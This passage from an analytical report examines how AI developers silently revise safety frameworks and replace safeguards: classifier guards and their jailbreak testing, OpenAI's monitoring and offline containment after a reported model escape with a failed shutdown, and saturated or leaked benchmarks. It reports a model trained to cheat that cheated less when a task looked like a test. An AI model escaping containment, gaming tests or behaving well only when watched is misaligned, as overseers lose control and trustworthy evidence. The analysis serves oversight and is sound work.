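The silent change affects which internal models a Risk Report must cover. Version 3.0 required a report to cover an internal model if it posed significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models. Version 3.1 changed the comparison to the models in earlier Risk Reports. If the last report covered a powerful internal model and Anthropic then builds another that is just as dangerous, the old rule would have required the next report to cover the new model, but the new rule may not. The new rule can also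 require coverage that the old one would not, if Anthropic has released a stronger public model since the last report. On its website, Anthropic described two clarifications and called all the other changes "smaller edits for style and clarity".

### What developers left out

Eight of the traced pairs came with a changelog or an announcement, and they contain 392 material changes. Developers announced 140 of these, partially announced 134 and did not mention 118. The unannounced share is 64% on the strict count, which includes partial announcements, and 30% on the lenient count, which excludes them. Partial announcements were about as common as omissions. In these cases, about a third of the total, developers pointed to the right part of the document but did not say what had changed there.

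Zhu also gives figures for the measures that protect models most directly. For mitigations, such as filters and other limits on how people use a model, the strict rate is 71% and the lenient rate is 29%. For security, the rates are 55% and 24%. There were only 34 changes to mitigations and 29 to security, so the difference between the two categories may be chance. The rates also cover improvements and additions as well as weakenings, so they don't show how many protections developers quietly loosened.

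The rates leave out xAI, which has never published an account of a revision. This matters a lot for mitigations, because xAI made 35 of the study's 69 material changes to them. If all of xAI's changes counted as silent, the strict rate across every kind of commitment would rise from 64% to about 71%. The rates also leave out Anthropic's redlined revisions, and including those would lower the strict rate.

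Zhu, the author, was the only human who worked on the coding behind these numbers. A version of Anthropic's Claude coded the entries first, and Zhu then checked the disputed and doubtful ones. When Zhu re-examined 249 entries on which repeat runs had disagreed, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% because many changes that had counted as silent turned out to have some vague mention. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty entries and got strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% in the final codes. The similar rates are reassuring, but the models are related to one another, they used Zhu's rulebook, and Anthropic is one of the companies in the study.

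The result also depends on how finely one divides a document. If a developer rewrites a section containing five commitments and describes the rewrite in one sentence, that can count as one announced change or several unannounced ones. When Zhu counted whole sections, and treated a section as announced if any change in it was announced, the strict rate dropped to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Even the strict rate can be generous to developers. In version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic promised to delete model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in some security situations. Version 3.0 doesn't include that promise. Zhu counted the change as announced because Anthropic had explained that it was moving away from hard unilateral commitments in general. Someone who read only Anthropic's announcement would not have known that the promise had existed or that it had been removed.

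I would therefore not lean on the exact percentages.

 The broader finding is sturdier, since on every way of counting, developers failed to pin down roughly half of the changes or more.

### Weakened, strengthened and added commitments

Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75%, the commitment became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. The share is still 70% without the mixed cases, which the rules count as weakenings.

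The 75% is a share of only the existing commitments that materially changed. Zhu's counts imply that about 43% of the roughly 540 existing commitments became weaker or left the framework, 14% became stronger, and the rest stayed materially the same. Developers also added 173 commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision.

Developers were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings and 74% of outright removals were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu thinks this fits a familiar pattern in which organisations describe what they add and say little about what they loosen, but doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write changelogs may simply be keen on the new measures.

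On the lenient reading, the gap nearly disappears, at 33% against 30%. Developers mentioned the general area of a weakening about as often as that of a strengthening, but were less likely to say which way it went. Zhu's test puts the chance of a gap this large at about 2% if direction made no difference, but that figure is less reliable than it looks because the test treats every change as independent, and all the changes in one revision share a changelog. The same pattern appears in seven of the eight pairs, though in one of those the gap is two percentage points and rests on four strengthenings. The asymmetry is probably real, but eight revisions are too few to be sure.

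### Changes without an explanation

xAI has revised its framework four times without explaining any of the changes. Stelling and colleagues compared its versions from February and August 2025. In February, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. In August, it wrote only that it "may" give vetted red teams or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and this too became something it "may" do.

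The revision as a whole was more mixed than these examples. Zhu found that xAI weakened, removed or relocated 17 commitments in August 2025, strengthened 10 and added 7. The June 2026 revision was larger, with 24 commitments weakened, removed or relocated, 10 strengthened and 10 added. It dropped xAI's commitment to deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The new version has general criteria for acceptable risk but no numerical limit on dishonesty.

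Google DeepMind published an announcement with its September 2025 revision, but it gave readers little help in finding what had been dropped or weakened. Stelling and colleagues found that the company had replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and changed its wording on safety cases from "will be updated" to "may be updated". Its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to refer to progress at, for example, twice the rate of 2020–2024, but now refers to progress faster than "historical rates". The announcement described the company's definitions as "sharpened". On the strict reading, Zhu counted all 17 weakenings in this revision as silent, compared with four of the seven strengthenings.

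Stelling and colleagues think changelogs that include reasons would help outsiders judge such edits. They present version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP as a better example because Anthropic explained at length why it gave up its pause commitment. But Zhu found that Anthropic had clearly identified only 28 of the 86 material changes in that revision. Anthropic explained its most important decision well, but it never mentioned, for instance, that it had dropped its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document without saying in the announcement where they had gone.

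In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it couldn't comply with its own safety procedures. In 2024 it silently replaced this wording with a promise to act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels until the required safeguards were ready. Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account, and Anthropic's changelog presents the commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards as one it was maintaining. Version 2.2 still required a pause in training in some cases, so one could argue that the commitment had changed more in form than in strength. But the changelog gave readers no reason to check whether it had changed at all.

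A long changelog can miss things too. The twelve-item changelog for OpenAI's 2025 revision omits a new footnote on models that OpenAI makes from an existing one by distilling it, fine-tuning it (training it further) or quantising it (storing its numbers less precisely to save memory). According to Zhu, such models will ordinarily need no additional safety measures under the footnote if the original was below the high threshold. This is sensible for a compressed copy, which is unlikely to be more capable than the original, but less obviously safe for fine-tuning, which can add abilities. The changelog also omits that OpenAI's earlier commitment to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing is now only a discretionary clause.

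Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a framework file with a different text but kept the same version number. Eight of the replacements made no material difference, and mostly fixed things like typos, links or a misspelt name. The exception was version 1.1 of Meta's framework, replaced by late March 2025. The new file still covered models that exceed the most advanced ones, but no longer those that only match them, and it changed the trigger for withholding a model.

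### Redlines, changelogs and announcements

The table compares what the different kinds of account offer. The rates for changelogs and announcements come from Zhu's eight pairs.

| Type of account | What a reader learns | What the reader still has to find out | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redline | Every change of wording | Which changes matter, their direction and the reasons | 0% | 0% |
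| Itemised changelog | The changes the developer chose to list, often with reasons | Anything unlisted, and the details behind broad entries | 61% | 29% |
| Narrative post | The main decisions and the thinking behind them | Most of the individual commitments affected | 70% | 32% |
| No account | Nothing beyond the new text | Everything | Not defined | Not defined |

The difference between changelogs and narrative posts could easily be due to chance. Randomly labeling three of the eight pairs as narrative produces a gap at least as large about 13% of the time.

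Zhu suggests that the number of separate items matters more than the format, and notes that Microsoft published six items and 86% of its changes were silent on the strict reading, while OpenAI published twelve and 57% were silent. But OpenAI also made twice as many material changes (42, compared with Microsoft's 21), so both companies published two items for every seven changes, and the number of items can't explain why a smaller share of OpenAI's changes were silent.

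The content of the changelog entries probably matters more. Meta's changelog records that its response to a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so a reader can see what Meta gave up. Microsoft's changelog records that the company adjusted how often it updates its framework to match regulation, but a reader has to compare both versions of the framework to learn that Microsoft used to discuss improvements every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve.

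A redline avoids the selection problem because software marks every edit, whether or not the developer thinks it is important. The zero in the table is partly true by definition, though, and Zhu checked it on only one revision, the small one described above. That redline marked fifteen passages, six of them editorial. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions but not for version 3.0, the comprehensive rewrite. A redline of a rewrite would mark almost the whole document, so readers would probably have needed a list of changes as well. Zhu recommends a list that gives every material change to a commitment, and the direction of each change, in a form that readers can check against the text.

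Outsiders can check what was dropped only if the old text is still available. Anthropic keeps every earlier version of the RSP online, so a patient reader can find all the unannounced changes, as Zhu did. Its compliance document has a changelog covering four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts them, so readers can't check the changelog against them. Anthropic documents changes to its safety goals more fully than changes to either document. It archives each goal it has completed or substantially changed, with the original wording and target date, and for the red-teaming goal it removed in October, it also explained how it had judged the goal complete.

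### Direction is not usefulness

None of these rates can show whether a measure worked. Zhu codes the text of a commitment, so retiring a useless test gets the same code as abandoning a vital safeguard. By these rules, Anthropic weakened a commitment when it gave up its sixfold buffer, even though it had found that it couldn't measure the buffer. Every commitment also counts equally, whether it concerns a pause in training or the frequency of a meeting. And a developer could bring its share of weakenings down to zero by never removing anything from its framework, even measures that had stopped working.

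xAI's limit on dishonesty is a good test of the difference. Dropping it without explanation was a weakening, and poor disclosure. But a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would have met the limit, so it is doubtful that the limit protected anyone. To find out, one would need to know whether xAI had ever held back or retrained a model because of it, and no comparison of the two texts can reveal that.

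## How are failing safeguards on AI models replaced?

Safeguards in use sometimes provide better evidence than the text of a framework, because a developer can measure what a filter misses, what it wrongly blocks and what it costs to run. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of these figures for safeguards they withdrew, rebuilt or extended.

### A detector of AI-written text

In January 2023, OpenAI released a free tool that estimated whether AI had written a piece of text. The company hoped it would help counter disinformation campaigns, cheating by students and chatbots posing as humans. No AI developer had a safety framework yet, so no written policy required the tool or governed its removal.

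OpenAI disclosed in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) that its classifier flagged only 26% of the AI-written texts in a test on difficult English samples. It also flagged 9% of the human-written texts.

Whether such a tool is any use depends on how common AI-written text is. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays, and AI wrote 50 of them. The tool flags 13 of the 50, along with about 86 of the 950 that students wrote themselves. The teacher now has 99 flagged essays, and 86 of them are honest work. More generally, if AI wrote a share p of the texts, then

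share of flags that are correct = 0.26p / (0.26p + 0.09(1 − p))

The chance that AI wrote a flagged text is 3% if AI wrote one text in a hundred, 24% if it wrote one in ten, and 74% if it wrote half. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only when AI wrote more than about 26% of the texts. The absence of a flag is also weak evidence that a person wrote the text. AI wrote 37 of the teacher's 901 unflagged essays, or 4%, compared with the 5% the teacher could have assumed without using the tool.

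Changing the threshold for flagging a text would not have fixed this. OpenAI had set it high to limit false accusations. A lower threshold would have caught more AI-written text, but more people would have been falsely accused.

OpenAI withdrew its detector of AI-written text on July 20, 2023, because of its "low rate of accuracy". The withdrawal note has no new measurements, and the error rates had looked bad from the first day. But OpenAI had released the detector partly to find out whether imperfect detectors are useful, so its six months of use were in effect a trial. OpenAI did not replace it, though the company said it was researching better ways to trace where a text comes from. It had little reason to wait for a successor, because removing such an inaccurate detector gave up almost no protection, and keeping it would do harm if a teacher acted on a wrong result.

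### Two generations of classifier guards

Anthropic needed a working replacement before it removed any of its classifier guards. The guards stopped most attacks, and they are part of what keeps its models from helping people make biological weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation of Anthropic's classifiers. One classifier screened what the user wrote, and another screened the model's answer as it appeared and could cut it off partway. Anthropic trained both on examples that an AI model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content (the "constitution"). Staff could cover a new threat by changing the list and generating new examples.

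The team tested two versions of the guards. The first was a prototype that put security ahead of convenience. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, offered up to $15,000 for success, and estimated that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, but the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. The second version was meant for everyday use. In tests with automated attacks, the model refused over 95% of them with the guards, compared with 14% without. The guards added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the share of real requests it refused by 0.38 percentage points.

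Anthropic's own further testing showed signs of failure. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from Anthropic, reports that someone had already found one universal jailbreak in a public bounty programme. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then identified two general weaknesses in the old design, which they traced to its judging questions and answers separately. They built a replacement in three steps and had people attack each version. In the table, a serious failure is any attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

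| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious failures found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe that passes suspicious cases to a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

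The first step more than halved the rate of serious failures, but the safeguards then needed 50% more compute. The second step offset this increase by using a small classifier to screen all traffic and send about 10% of it to a larger one. The small classifier could be oversensitive because a false alarm led to a second check rather than a refusal.

In the third step, the team replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers Claude computes internally while it writes an answer. Claude computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and the final decision combines its score with the larger classifier's. The team found that a probe and a classifier tend to share fewer mistakes than two classifiers do, so the pair works better than either one alone.

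The new system has much less overhead than the old one, and the reduction is plausible. Anthropic puts the new overhead at roughly 1%, which is consistent with 3.5% of the old 23.7%, or about 0.8%.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's reported 87% drop, from 0.38% of requests to 0.05%. The older figure comes from different classifiers, which Anthropic had trained to block information on chemical weapons. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first generation for their comparison, it refused 0.073% of requests, so wrongful refusals fell by about a third at most. Both intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one.

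The evidence suggests that the final system is more robust than the first-generation one, but it is weak for so many queries because serious failures were so rare. If the two systems were equally robust, luck alone would produce a result this favourable to the final one about 15% of the time. The evidence for reading questions and answers together is stronger. The three designs that do so had 8 serious failures in 993,000 queries between them. If reading the two together made no difference, luck alone would produce a result this favourable less than 5% of the time. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the guards protected different Claude models and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty terms. Determined testers often defeat published defences, and specialists outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table.

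Despite these doubts, Anthropic measured the old safeguard and the new one on the same scale, which it had not done for any of its fifteen removals from the RSP. It also ran the final system for a month on real traffic as a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system scores requests without acting on its scores. The old pair of classifiers were then no longer needed, so the new system replaced them rather than adding another layer. The weak point is that the published figures come from Anthropic's own programme rather than an independent one, although British and American government testers also attacked various versions.

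### What "equally or more robust" allows

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) allows safeguards to be replaced as long as the protections stay "equally or more robust". In the policy, Anthropic also promises classifier guards "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which sets a fixed baseline.

These two phrases leave it unclear whether each replacement must match the one before it, so that the standard never falls, or only match the first generation. Under the second reading, Anthropic could later swap its current safeguards for weaker ones, provided the result was no worse than what it had in early 2025. The phrase "maintain or improve", in the same passage, favours the stricter reading but doesn't settle the matter.

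The policy also does not define robustness, and different measures of it can give different results. The second and third designs in the table had nearly the same rate of serious failures, but testers needed less time on average to find one in the third. The third design is therefore about as robust as the second when measured by failures per query, but weaker when measured by how long an attacker has to work. Anthropic did not have to choose between measures, because the final design did well on most of them. It would have to choose if a future replacement were cheaper but let slightly more attacks through.

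Other safeguards have a looser standard. Once Anthropic describes a mitigation in a Risk Report, it must either keep to that description or report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. This allows a small increase in risk, or a significant one if Anthropic tried hard to avoid it.

Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover noteworthy cases in which the company's practices changed or departed from what the previous report described, even temporarily, and explain how this affected the overall risk. This would include a case in which Anthropic switched off a filter for a week and then restored it. But Anthropic decides what is noteworthy, and the public may not learn of a change until months later.

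Anthropic also decides whether a replacement is good enough. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approves the relevant deployment decisions. The officer and the chief executive approve each Risk Report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can ask for an outside review of a report, but Anthropic does not need outside approval to change a classifier.

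### Monitoring that did not cover every run

OpenAI learned of a gap in its monitoring from the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the old system concentrated on models that OpenAI's own staff were using and on its most advanced runs of reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI considered these the most dangerous because they combine capable models with tools and access to sensitive systems. The system did not cover every other training run or test in which a model could use tools.

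The incident showed that the old monitoring wasn't running everywhere it was needed, but gave no evidence that it missed bad behaviour where it was running. OpenAI could have applied the same system more widely. Instead, it expanded the coverage and redesigned the system at the same time.

The new system works in stages, like Anthropic's classifier guards. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These use more computing power and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

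OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a sensible default, because the teams are expected to pause even if they are unsure. But if both steps take the full time, a model could carry on for an hour, which is long for software that works much faster than people.

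OpenAI requires the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. In August, it also began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools, for any purpose. This was a precaution, since OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their output, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* likened this to giving up a fifth of a computing cluster, which overstates it unless everything on the cluster is monitored. The overhead is still far above the 1% that Anthropic reports for its classifier guards. The two systems do different jobs, since OpenAI's investigators have to follow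 long chains of actions and not just a conversation. But Anthropic's first generation added 23.7%, so OpenAI may be able to reduce its overhead too.

OpenAI relied on pausing work while it built the new system. Right after the incident, it paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked workloads one by one before letting them resume. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Maundrill (2026) reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI had also paused internal work on Astra on August 7 until it could meet stricter security requirements.

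OpenAI made all of these decisions itself. Its August account describes the coverage and cost of the new monitoring in useful detail, but gives no detection rate for the old system or the new one. Outsiders can therefore tell that OpenAI now monitors more of its models, but they can't tell how much more the new system would catch.

### From restricted internet access to none

In August, OpenAI also tightened the isolation of its research systems. It designed the new controls so that a single breach would not give a model unauthorised internet access.

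On September 20, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused training again and that the mechanism for shutting the model down had failed. OpenAI therefore had evidence against both the safeguard meant to contain the model and the one meant to stop it.

In October, OpenAI said it would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). This replaced restricted internet access with none. A restricted connection is safe only if the restrictions hold against everything a capable model might try, whereas a model with no connection has far fewer options. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the replacement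 as an "offline world" with several layers of isolation.

OpenAI tested the new containment by having its strongest models attack it, and they found weaknesses. Finding failures this way is better than learning of them from another escape, and OpenAI can repeat the test each time its models improve. The word "offline" describes the containment's design, and OpenAI still has to test whether that design works.

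The shutdown mechanism changed as well. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's November safety post, OpenAI now stops a training job automatically if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads in general, it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This is much faster than the half-hour steps of August, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the 35 seconds start when someone or something gives the order and don't include the time it takes to notice a problem.

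OpenAI kept its monitoring when it took models offline, and the two measures protect against each other's failures. Working isolation leaves fewer dangerous events for the monitoring to catch, and the monitoring can trigger the shutdown if isolation fails. OpenAI mainly removed the models' access to the live internet, which was a convenience for research and had never been a safeguard.

### Holding back models until the filters improve

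In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models after concluding that its misuse classifiers were not good enough for them. It had no better ones ready, so it would wait until it had improved them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

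Anthropic announced other delays in the same essay that are easy to confuse with this one. It had limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls, and it put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident had prompted the training delay. Johnson's article applies the six weeks to the release, but in the passage it quotes, Amodei sets a condition for ending the pause on releases and gives no end date.

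A safeguard can become inadequate without any change in its error rate, because each attack it misses matters more as the model becomes more capable. A filter that lets through one attack in many thousands may be adequate for a model that can give an attacker only modest help, but inadequate for one that can do most of the attacker's work.

The "equally or more robust" clause doesn't deal with this problem because it compares Anthropic's protections with its earlier protections, not with what a new model can do. Anthropic could have released a much stronger model behind its existing classifiers and still kept that promise. In the policy, Anthropic says it expects to be able to argue that its models don't make catastrophic attacks significantly more likely, but it doesn't guarantee this. The pause therefore went beyond the firm commitment in the RSP, and Anthropic's leaders chose it using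 their own judgement.

The pause left the existing classifiers in place on models already in use. For new models, Anthropic avoided choosing between an inadequate filter and none by not releasing them to the general public. OpenAI similarly stopped its riskier runs in the summer until monitoring could cover them. Holding back in this way protects the public well while it lasts, but the expense puts pressure on the company to finish the new safeguard or to decide that the old one is good enough. Amodei is counting on the first effect. Johnson reports that Amodei favours pauses in training over limits on computing power because pauses give companies a reason to build safer technology.

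Outsiders can't easily tell which effect is stronger. Anthropic's explanation, as Johnson quotes it, includes no error rate for the current classifiers, no target for the improved ones, and no details about which kinds of misuse they handle badly. OpenAI released its text detector, since withdrawn, with two percentages that anyone could check. Anthropic has some reason for secrecy, since precise details of a filter's weaknesses could help attackers, but it could publish a target without describing any weakness.

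Some people outside Anthropic's chain of command may be able to see more. Johnson reports that the company has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. New classifiers would also be a noteworthy change in mitigations, so the next Risk Report after Anthropic introduces them should describe them and discuss how well they work. If Anthropic resumes releases before that report comes out, the public will have to take its word for the improvement until then.

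## What happens when a safety test stops giving information?

Anthropic held back its new models in November because it judged them too capable for its existing filters. Developers usually base such judgements on tests, so a test is a safety measure even though it doesn't block anything. A framework calls for stronger protection only once someone concludes that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Safeguards therefore come too late if the test underestimates the model's capabilities, and too early if it overestimates them. Adding safeguards too early costs money and makes the next warning easier to ignore.

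A test is informative only if models that have crossed the threshold tend to get different results from models that haven't. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result | threshold crossed) / P(result | threshold not crossed)

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. A model above the threshold would fail the test 5% of the time, and one below it would fail 90% of the time. If the model fails, the chance drops to 0.6%. A year later, models are better in general, so those below the threshold pass 95% of the time and those above it always pass. A pass now raises the chance only from 10% to 10.5%, so the developer learns almost nothing from it.

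A safety test can stop giving information because models get too good for it, saw the answers in training, or recognise that they are being tested.

### Tests that models have outgrown

Researchers call a test saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer shows which is better. Anthropic gives every new model the same optimisation task. According to Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm that summarised Anthropic's figures, a skilled researcher achieves about a fourfold speedup in four to eight hours. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved 52-fold by April 2026. While models scored below the researcher, the task was some evidence that they couldn't replace one. Now that they score far above the researcher, the task can't show whether they could do the rest of a researcher's job, such as choosing what to study.

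Harder tests don't last long either. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

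Anthropic has built a replacement, CoBench, which Mowshowitz describes in a commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. It asks a model to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic ran into and has already solved. Anthropic estimates that a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%, but nobody has yet seen what a model with that score can do. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic left out tasks that Mythos Preview already did reliably. This gives later models room to improve, but it also lowers Mythos Preview's score, so part of Model 2's lead over it may come from the selection.

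### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI created the set in 2024, after engineers screened 1,699 problems for flaws. The company tracks this kind of programming ability under its Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the set, and it explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

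The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limits or flaws in the problems explained the slow progress. It audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In most of these, passing the hidden tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description.

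Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If they were unsolvable and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, and the best models were already within three points of that.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. To find out whether models had seen the material in training, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some problems. Google's model did so for one problem given only the problem's ID.

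Flawed tests make a model look less capable than it is, which is the dangerous error for a safety decision, while leaked answers make it look more capable. A developer can't correct a score for both without knowing how large each effect is.

This was a retirement in the strict sense, and OpenAI published better evidence for it than Anthropic did for any of its fifteen removals. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement after checking it for leaks, but audited its tasks only later. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Since only about 70% of the tasks were sound, the best model must have passed some broken ones, through prior knowledge, a lucky guess or lax tests.

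### Models that recognise a test

Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the company believes.

Recognizing a test matters if it changes what the model does, and there is some evidence that it can. Mowshowitz describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by cheating. The model cheated significantly less when the researchers presented a task as a test for cheating. Because Anthropic deliberately trained this model to cheat, the result shows that such a change is possible but doesn't establish how released models behave.

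Anthropic argues that its tests of behaviour are only partly undermined when a model recognises them. Mowshowitz thinks recognition could undermine them quite a bit, most of all if the model is dangerous. His point follows from Bayes' rule, because good behaviour in a test is reassuring only if a dangerous model would have behaved worse, and a dangerous model that knows it is being tested has a reason to behave well.

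### Redefining the threshold for AI research

As its tests of particular skills stopped giving information, Anthropic relied more on an overall judgement. The clearest case is its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Such AI could bring on all the other dangers faster than people can prepare for them. The definitions below come from Anthropic's policy and changelog and, for versions 2.1 and 3.0, from GovAI's comparison.

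| Version | What meets the threshold | Anthropic's reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | AI that can significantly advance AI development | Progress could outpace its ability to assess risks |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Lower level: AI that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Higher level: AI that dramatically speeds up effective scaling | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
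| 3.0 (February 2026) | AI that can fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Part of the general rewrite |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same danger, with revised criteria | To reflect its underlying intent better |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | AI that can replace all research staff at competitive cost, or a doubled pace of progress that AI plausibly explains | To capture the start of runaway self-improvement |

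"Effective scaling" combines growth in computing power with gains from more efficient algorithms. Version 3.0 kept the measure that Anthropic had already used for the higher level and dropped the lower level at a time when Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out. Anthropic no longer had to decide whether it could rule out the lower level, or write the affirmative case that would have followed if it could not.

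In version 3.4, doubling the pace means making two years of progress at the old pace in one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple in a year, effective scale grew 3 × 3 = 9 times a year. At double the pace, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times in one year, not 18. The scenario Anthropic fears most is much faster. According to Mowshowitz, the August report describes growth of 1,000 to 10 billion times within a year and treats the doubling as an early warning.

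Anthropic also requires the pace to be double both the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI and the pace it would expect without that help. If progress would naturally have slowed to half its old speed but AI tools kept it at the old speed, AI would have doubled the pace compared with what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic decided in July that this wouldn't count, because the gains from AI might only keep offsetting the slowdown. That is a sensible reading of a threshold for runaway progress, but in this example half the company's progress would come from AI and the threshold would still not be met.

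Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, a week before the date that the August Risk Report covers, so Anthropic changed the definition shortly before applying it to a close case. Mowshowitz expects developers to modify a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and wants the bar for changing rules to be much higher when an event is pending. Anthropic gave a reason for the change and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

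### From a staff survey to a forecast

The first Risk Report under the new policy, in February 2026, relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report's argument that the risk from automated research was very low and found the evidence inadequate. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended substantially on evidence that wasn't public.

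By August, Anthropic was looking directly at the pace of progress, and it told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

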